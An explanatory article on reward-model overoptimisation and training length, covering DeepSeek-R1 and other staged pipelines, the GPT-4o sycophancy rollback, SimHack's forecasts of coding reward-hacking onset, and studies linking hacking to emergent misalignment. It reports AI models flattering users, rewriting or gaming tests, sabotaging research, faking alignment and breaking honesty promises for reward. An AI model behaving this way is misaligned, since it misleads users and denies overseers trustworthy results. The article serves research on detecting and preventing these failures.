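The plot shows that a policy's reward can rise while its ability seriously declines, but it does not show when helpfulness peaks. Codeforces measures programming, whereas the reward model was supposed to measure how useful an answer is to the person who asked. A policy's everyday answers could start getting worse before or after its programming does. The paper also does not derive the 400-step limit from the plot, so another team can't use the plot to calculate its own limit.

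The published scores from before and after the last stage are encouraging:

| Test | Before the last stage | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general instructions (win rate) | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard, difficult user requests (win rate) | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| IF-Eval, following exact instructions | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 78.1% | 79.8% |
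| C-SimpleQA, factual questions in Chinese | 66.9% | 63.7% |

The Codeforces rating rose this time, but the table covers all 1,700 steps together, so the rating could have risen during the first 1,300 and fallen slightly during the last 400. The ArenaHard gain may also overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. If that format favours a certain style of answer, both the reward and the test would favour it.

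### Why capping one reward differs from stopping the run

Ending a training run stops the optimisation of every reward at once, which works badly when some rewards should be optimised for longer than others. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for thousands of steps, but thought it risky to use preference rewards for more than a few hundred steps.

Suppose that training on the helpfulness reward works best for 400 steps and that reasoning keeps improving for all 1,700. If the team used both rewards from the start, it could stop at step 400 and give up 1,300 steps of progress in reasoning, or continue to step 1,700 and optimise the helpfulness reward for more than four times its best length. OpenAI's 2022 formula predicts that a run without a KL penalty would lose its whole gain well before then. Adding the helpfulness reward at step 1,300 lets the team use each reward for its best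 length.

The rule-based rewards also stay in use during the last 400 steps. If the policy gives worse answers to coding problems, it gets less reward on them, which discourages the kind of decline shown in the appendix. This protects only the abilities the rules can test, so it would not stop the policy from becoming wordier or more flattering in its answers to general questions.

The order of the training stages matters as well as the cap on preference steps. If the 400 preference steps came first, the 1,300 steps of reasoning training that followed might undo some of what the policy had learned about helpfulness. Because the preference steps come last, no later training weakens their effect or corrects any faults they introduce. The policy has also been through long reasoning training by then, so its answers may already differ from those in the reward model's data when the preference steps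 begin.

Under the same cap on training steps, policies can move different distances. DeepSeek's first reinforcement-learning stage used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but every 400 steps the team replaced the reference model, from which the divergence is measured, with the latest policy. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's movement without keeping it close to its starting point. The last stage kept most of the same settings. If it also replaced the reference model in this way, the number of preference steps limited the total movement more than the penalty did. A team with a higher learning rate, or a reward model that separates the policy's answers more widely, could move the policy too far in 400 steps.

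### Where later models use the learned reward

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply DeepSeek's reasoning to a whole sequence of training stages. Rufus-Air is an Amazon model built on an open base model with 106 billion parameters. It is trained in eight stages, and only the last uses a learned preference reward. The team chose this order to give the policy less time to exploit such a reward.

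In the last stage, the team trained the policy against an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a penalty for overlong answers. Every five steps, the team used the same reward model to score the policy's answers to prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of ArenaHard. The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

Tests with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, are better evidence of quality than these scores. During the stage, Rufus-Air's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. On three web-search tests, two scores hardly changed and the third fell from 54.0 to 51.4. The checkpoint was clearly better than the starting model for open-ended requests, but these results don't show whether iteration 20 or 40 would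 have been better.

The choice of prompts also mattered. When Chang and colleagues trained on prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model could not reliably score responses to these prompts, so the team switched to 75,815 simpler prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. Stopping the HelpSteer3 run sooner would have limited the decline, but the policy would have gained little.

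NVIDIA has tried both orders. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained on verifiable rewards first and a preference reward afterwards. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training on the preference reward first, because this made answers less wordy and repetitive and so left more room for reasoning within the length limit. For Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA used no KL penalty and removed mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from the preference stage so that it would not interfere with later stages.

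An early preference stage leaves time to repair lost abilities, but *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes damage that persisted. Training with a preference reward both with and without a visible reasoning phase slightly improved some test scores, but it made the model so much worse at following instructions that the team could not fully recover the gains from earlier training on verifiable rewards. The team then used the preference reward only with the reasoning phase switched on. These reports don't support either order with a controlled comparison, and Chang and colleagues say that their order worked but may not be the best.

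The published lengths look very different in steps, but less so in the number of answers the policy wrote:

| Model | Training with a learned preference reward | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 500 batches | about 256,000 |
| Llama 2 | 200–400 iterations | 102,000–205,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | last 400 of 1,700 steps | up to 205,000 |
| Rufus-Air | 29 iterations | 119,000–238,000 |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is based on an assumed 512 answers per step, the number used in its first reinforcement-learning stage. It includes answers to reasoning problems, which the reward models did not score. The figure for Rufus-Air is based on assumed batches of 4,096 to 8,192 answers in the last stage, as in the team's earlier reasoning and coding stages.

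These numbers are a reasonable first guess for where to place checkpoints, but not a safe limit. OpenAI's summarisation run used a million answers, with a stronger KL penalty. The same number of answers can also produce different amounts of training. Llama 2's software made eight weight updates for every 512 answers, while DeepSeek-R1's made one update for the same number, though with a learning rate three times as high. None of the teams published a curve of human judgements, so we can't tell how close each model came to the peak.

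### GPT-4o: a decline that no test recorded

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

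The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably made the problem worse, because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had already concluded in its first explanation that April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

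Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's own test sets, including tests of behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users than to the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

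The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests also record direct preferences and how much people use the model. If flattery earns more thumbs-up ratings, it can raise both the reward in training and the test result. This is a commercial example of the problem with using human approval as a gold standard, with the added difficulty that the harm may appear only after many conversations.

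No stopping rule based on these measures alone could have detected the decline. If OpenAI had saved ten checkpoints and chosen the one with the best A/B result, it would have tended to pick a more sycophantic one, provided that sycophancy grew during the run and users liked it. Stopping when test scores fell would not have helped either, because the scores generally looked good. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not test for sycophancy.

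A simple test for sycophancy uses a few hundred prompts in which the user states a false belief or proposes a bad plan, and counts how often the model agrees. Running the test at each checkpoint would show whether and when agreement began to grow. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results are good, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. Testing before release can prevent a bad launch, and testing during training as well may let the team return to an earlier checkpoint instead of discarding the whole run.

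OpenAI did not name training length as a cause, and neither post compares checkpoints from within the run. The case is therefore not evidence that a shorter run would have helped. OpenAI's explanation concerns the balance between rewards, which can determine whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic.

In an invented example, suppose that agreeing with a user's bad plan costs an answer 1 point on the main reward and gains it 3 points on the user-feedback reward. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, agreement changes the total reward by

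−0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6,

so training discourages it. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the change is

−0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = +0.2,

so training encourages it. With the first set of weights, a longer run would make the model less sycophantic. With the second, a shorter run might limit the sycophancy, but it would also give up some of the improvement in everything else that the rewards measure correctly. Correcting the weights would address the cause.

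## Coding tasks with exploitable tests: when hacking takes over and what follows

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks usually takes its reward from automatic tests, as in DeepSeek-R1, rather than from a learned reward model. But tests can have loopholes too. If the policy can rewrite the tests, or has access to the only examples they check, it can get full reward without solving the problem.

Quality may fall much more suddenly when the policy can exploit a coding task's tests. A reward model that slightly overrates long answers shifts the policy towards them gradually, but a hack that passes the tests earns full reward the first time the policy tries it, and training reinforces it like any other success. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is a hack and each training step raises the odds of hacking by 10%. Hacks reach 1% of responses after about 48 steps, which a team reading a few samples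 would probably miss. They reach half of all responses by step 97 and 90% by step 120.

### Sudden shifts in simulated tasks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found early evidence of such shifts in simulations without language models. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. With five of these rewards, larger policy networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five, the policy's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

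In one traffic task, the policy controls a car joining a motorway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the policy is rewarded for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car before it could join, so motorway traffic never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped car stuck.

These shifts came with larger networks rather than longer training. Pan and colleagues varied the number of training steps in only one task, a version of Riverraid whose reward penalised jerky movement too lightly. With more training, the true reward rose and then fell. Varying network size on what appears to be the same task caused no such fall, so a flawed reward that looks safe across model sizes may still do harm in a longer run.

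There was little early warning, because in most tasks the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated, both in the first 1% of training and at the checkpoint with the highest flawed reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report results for failed on at least one task, ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

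### When half the responses are hacks

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) study when reward hacking occurs in language models. They define the *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's responses are hacks. If a run never reaches that level, they use its last step as the onset.

They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems from LeetCode. Their 325 runs covered 33 *recipes*, which differed in the model, the choice and order of problems, the number of responses per problem, the learning rate or the KL penalty. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours and produced more than 19 million responses.

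A response earns 0.5 points if its code compiles, and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check that the researchers planted. In 305 of the runs, the prompt mentions that a run_tests() function will grade the solution but does not show the function's code. The weaker check runs whatever version of that function the policy writes, so the policy can grade its own work. In the other 20 runs, the weaker check uses only the examples printed in the problem, and the policy can memorise their answers.

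The initial hacking rate did not determine the timing of the onset in these experiments, although earlier work had found it informative. One policy with a higher initial rate took substantially longer to reach the onset than one with a lower rate. Even with the same initial policy, the timing of the onset changed when the researchers changed the order of problems, the learning rate or the number of responses, and it varied between repeated runs with the same settings.

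Chance matters because training can reinforce only the hacks that the policy happens to write. If one response in 1,000 is a hack, a step with 256 responses has about a 23% chance of containing at least one. Raising the number of responses per problem from 16 to 64 gives 1,024 responses per step and raises that chance to 64%. This fits the researchers' finding that more responses per problem can lead to an earlier onset.

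Training on easy problems first also led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in the run, when hacks have few correct solutions to compete with. GRPO's scoring would strengthen this effect because it measures each response's reward in standard deviations from the average for the same problem. A hack that is the only success among 16 responses scores 3.9, but it scores only 0.9 if eight of the others solve the problem honestly.

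### How SimHack simulates a run

For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that the policy's next response will be correct, a hack or something else. It does not model the network's weights. The researchers estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the initial policy, with 1,024 responses per problem in the run_tests() setting. At each simulated step, the simulator draws responses at random for the scheduled problems and then updates the probabilities.

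Take a problem that starts at 20% correct, 1% hacks and 79% other. The software stores the first two as log-odds against "other":

correct: log(0.20/0.79) = −1.37

hack: log(0.01/0.79) = −4.37.

Suppose that a draw of 16 responses contains three correct solutions, one hack and 12 failures that compile. Each of the four successes scores 1.7 by GRPO's measure. The simulator uses these scores to calculate how far to move each of the log-odds:

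change = A · (movement so far) + b

Here b is the change added by the latest responses, and A strengthens or weakens the effect of earlier training. Both depend on the responses to every problem in the batch, so a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. The researchers fit the strength of these effects to a few real *reference runs*. The software also scales the change by the learning rate and smooths it across steps.

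In this invented example, let the change be +0.3 for correct solutions and +1.0 for hacks. The log-odds become −1.07 and −3.37, which convert to 24.8% correct, 2.5% hacks and 72.7% other. Repeating the same change gives:

| Step | Correct | Hack | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 2.5% | 72.7% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 6.0% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 13.5% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 33.2% | 27.3% | 39.5% |
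| 5 | 28.3% | 46.8% | 24.9% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 66.9% | 13.1% |

A real run would change more slowly and less evenly, but the example shows why a team should not treat the onset as the peak. Correct solutions are most common at steps 3 and 4. At the onset, in step 6, the policy solves no more problems than it did before training.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all trained with the same recipe. They then used it to predict the onset of hacking for eight recipes with the larger model, simulating 100 runs of each. They also trained ten real runs per recipe, using five as the ground truth and the other five as a rival forecast, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

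| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation with the true order of the recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss on the 20th percentile (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulator can beat real runs because the median of only five runs is noisy. The average errors make both methods look slightly better than they are. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both methods have an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached the onset, so the last step of each run was counted instead. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The rank correlation is also based on only eight recipes.

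The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities takes additional compute, because sampling 1,024 responses for each of 992 problems produces about a million responses, roughly as many as the larger model generates in 20 average training runs. A team has to do this only once for each initial policy, and it involves no weight updates, but the method is useful mainly when there are many recipes to compare.

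The researchers used it to simulate a range of problem orders, then picked four promising ones that they had designed by hand and tested them in real training. They compared these with a random order and three simple rules: easy problems first, hack-prone problems first and hack-prone problems last. On average, training ran 96.6% longer before the onset of hacking with the four chosen orders than with the comparison orders. The improvement over a random order alone may be smaller, because the comparison includes the easy-first order, which made hacking start earlier.

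Accuracy before hacking began, counting only correct solutions without a hack, was 4.7% higher in relative terms, equivalent to solving about 52% of problems instead of 50%. Nearly doubling the hack-free part of the run therefore improved the policy's coding only a little, and the main benefit was a wider safety margin.

The fitted simulator also ranks problems by how strongly a hack on each one spreads to the rest. In the memorisation setting, the top-ranked problem is to count the ways to colour a grid. The policy's program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. A team could inspect highly ranked problems before training and repair or remove them.

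### From a forecast to a training length

Training until the median forecast of the onset is risky, because half of all runs would reach the onset earlier. Deng and colleagues also predict the 20th percentile as a more conservative limit. If 20 of 100 simulated runs reach the onset by step 110, a team would plan for 110 steps. If the forecast is right, hacks would still be a minority at the end of training in about four out of five runs.

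The researchers score this forecast with a loss that penalises an overestimate four times as heavily as an underestimate. If the true 20th percentile is 100 steps, a forecast of 120 has a loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a forecast of 80 has a loss of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. For three of the eight recipes, SimHack's loss was between 0.14 and 0.16. An overestimate of 18–20% would produce such a loss, but an underestimate would have to exceed 70%, so the forecasts for these recipes were probably about a fifth too long. In the example, a team could shorten its plan from 110 steps to 88 to allow for errors of this size.

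Stopping at the onset may also be too late, since the share of correct solutions can peak well before half of the responses are hacks. A threshold of 10% would suit a team that wants to stop near the peak. The definition allows any threshold, but Deng and colleagues tested only 50%.

A team can also use the detector that labels hacks to stop the run automatically, like the signals described earlier. Adding the detector's verdict to the reward is riskier, because the policy may learn to hide its hacks.

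The method has been tried only under favourable conditions. The researchers planted both loopholes and knew what to look for. They used small models and trained only a small set of added weights. The reference runs also had the same problems and loophole as the runs they were used to predict. A larger model might find a hack that the smaller one never wrote, and the simulator would have no data on how that hack spreads.

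A detector that misses hacks would also make the onset appear later than it is. In the memorisation setting, a response counts as a hack only if it passes every printed example and fails every other test, so a program that memorised the examples but passed one hidden test by luck would count as "other". But in the run_tests() setting, even a correct solution counts as a hack if the policy also wrote an overly lenient test function, so the onset there measures cheating more directly than lost quality.

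### A doubled run with little decline

Hacking does not always take over when training runs longer. Duan, Jiao and colleagues (*ViCo*, 2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write code that reproduces a chart from an image. The reward compares the reproduced chart with the original on text, layout, style and colours. The team doubled the usual run to 2,000 steps to look for late reward hacking, and had GPT-4o, which was not part of the reward, judge the checkpoints.

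The reward and the GPT-4o judge's score rose together for most of the run. After step 1,500, the judge's score fell from 3.6 to 3.5; the best commercial model scored 9.0 on the same benchmark. Duan and colleagues recommend stopping between 1,000 and 1,500 steps, mainly to save computing time.

The kind of reward mattered more than training length. When the team used an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model as the judge in training, the reward soon neared its maximum while the independent score stayed low. The original reward was harder to exploit, probably because it is hard for a policy to match a chart's words, positions and colours without reproducing much of the chart.

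This is a counterexample to the idea that a long run must end in hacking, but it doesn't show that test suites are safe, because the chart reward has no planted shortcut that gives full marks. GPT-4o could also have missed a moderate decline, since its ratings of complicated charts had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with people's.

### Does hacking lead to wider misconduct?

A policy that learns to hack may also behave worse on tasks unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad misconduct that develops from training on a narrow task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied it at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments.

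According to a summary of the experiment quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, other misconduct appeared at the "exact point" where the model learned to hack. The model considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors, sabotaged research and pretended to be better aligned than it was.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports similar timing. Misalignment scores rose clearly when hacking began, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed up the Anthropic study outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The title suggests that the effect appeared there only in part.

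If misconduct spreads as soon as the policy learns the hack, stopping training shortly afterwards is too late. The team would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the hacking rate began to rise.

In both the Anthropic study and *Shallow Beliefs*, training prompts that presented hacking as acceptable greatly reduced the wider misconduct, even though the policy still hacked. Strict instructions against hacking increased this misconduct in Anthropic's experiments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. *Shallow Beliefs* also trained the model on invented documents to teach it in advance that hacking was acceptable. The model adopted the belief, but this did not protect it from emergent misalignment. A permissive prompt also leaves the loophole open, so code quality can still fall and the team still needs to stop training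 in time.

A later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), found a narrower effect. The researchers trained a version of Claude Opus on the most flawed environments they could find. The resulting model cheated on many benchmarks, but on requests unrelated to hacking or grading it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and putting the grader in plain view.

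The two Anthropic studies therefore differ on how far misconduct spreads beyond graded tasks. Two explanations are possible, but neither is established. The starting models may explain part of the difference, since the 2025 team began with a pretrained model, while the 2026 model was a version of Claude and may have had more training in good conduct. The 2026 model may also have treated cheating as an expected part of a flawed test, much as if it had received a permissive prompt.

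Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied how a model's response to its grader changes over a long training run. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities run with no safety training. They call a model *reward-seeking* if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

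The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
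|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly followed the grader on neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's choices changed much less over the run. So the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just easier to influence.

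The checkpoints had no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The promise test covers only two points in the run, too few to show whether the change was gradual or sudden. A separate experiment links the tendency to hacking more directly, because training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5.

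The o3 results fit the narrower of the two Anthropic findings, since in both cases the model's conduct depended on what it believed about its grader. A team comparing checkpoints should therefore test each one both with ordinary requests and with requests where the model can see a grader, because a late checkpoint could look harmless on ordinary requests alone. Its scores on hidden coding tests might also still be rising, which would favour the later checkpoint even as the model became more willing to break a promise for reward.
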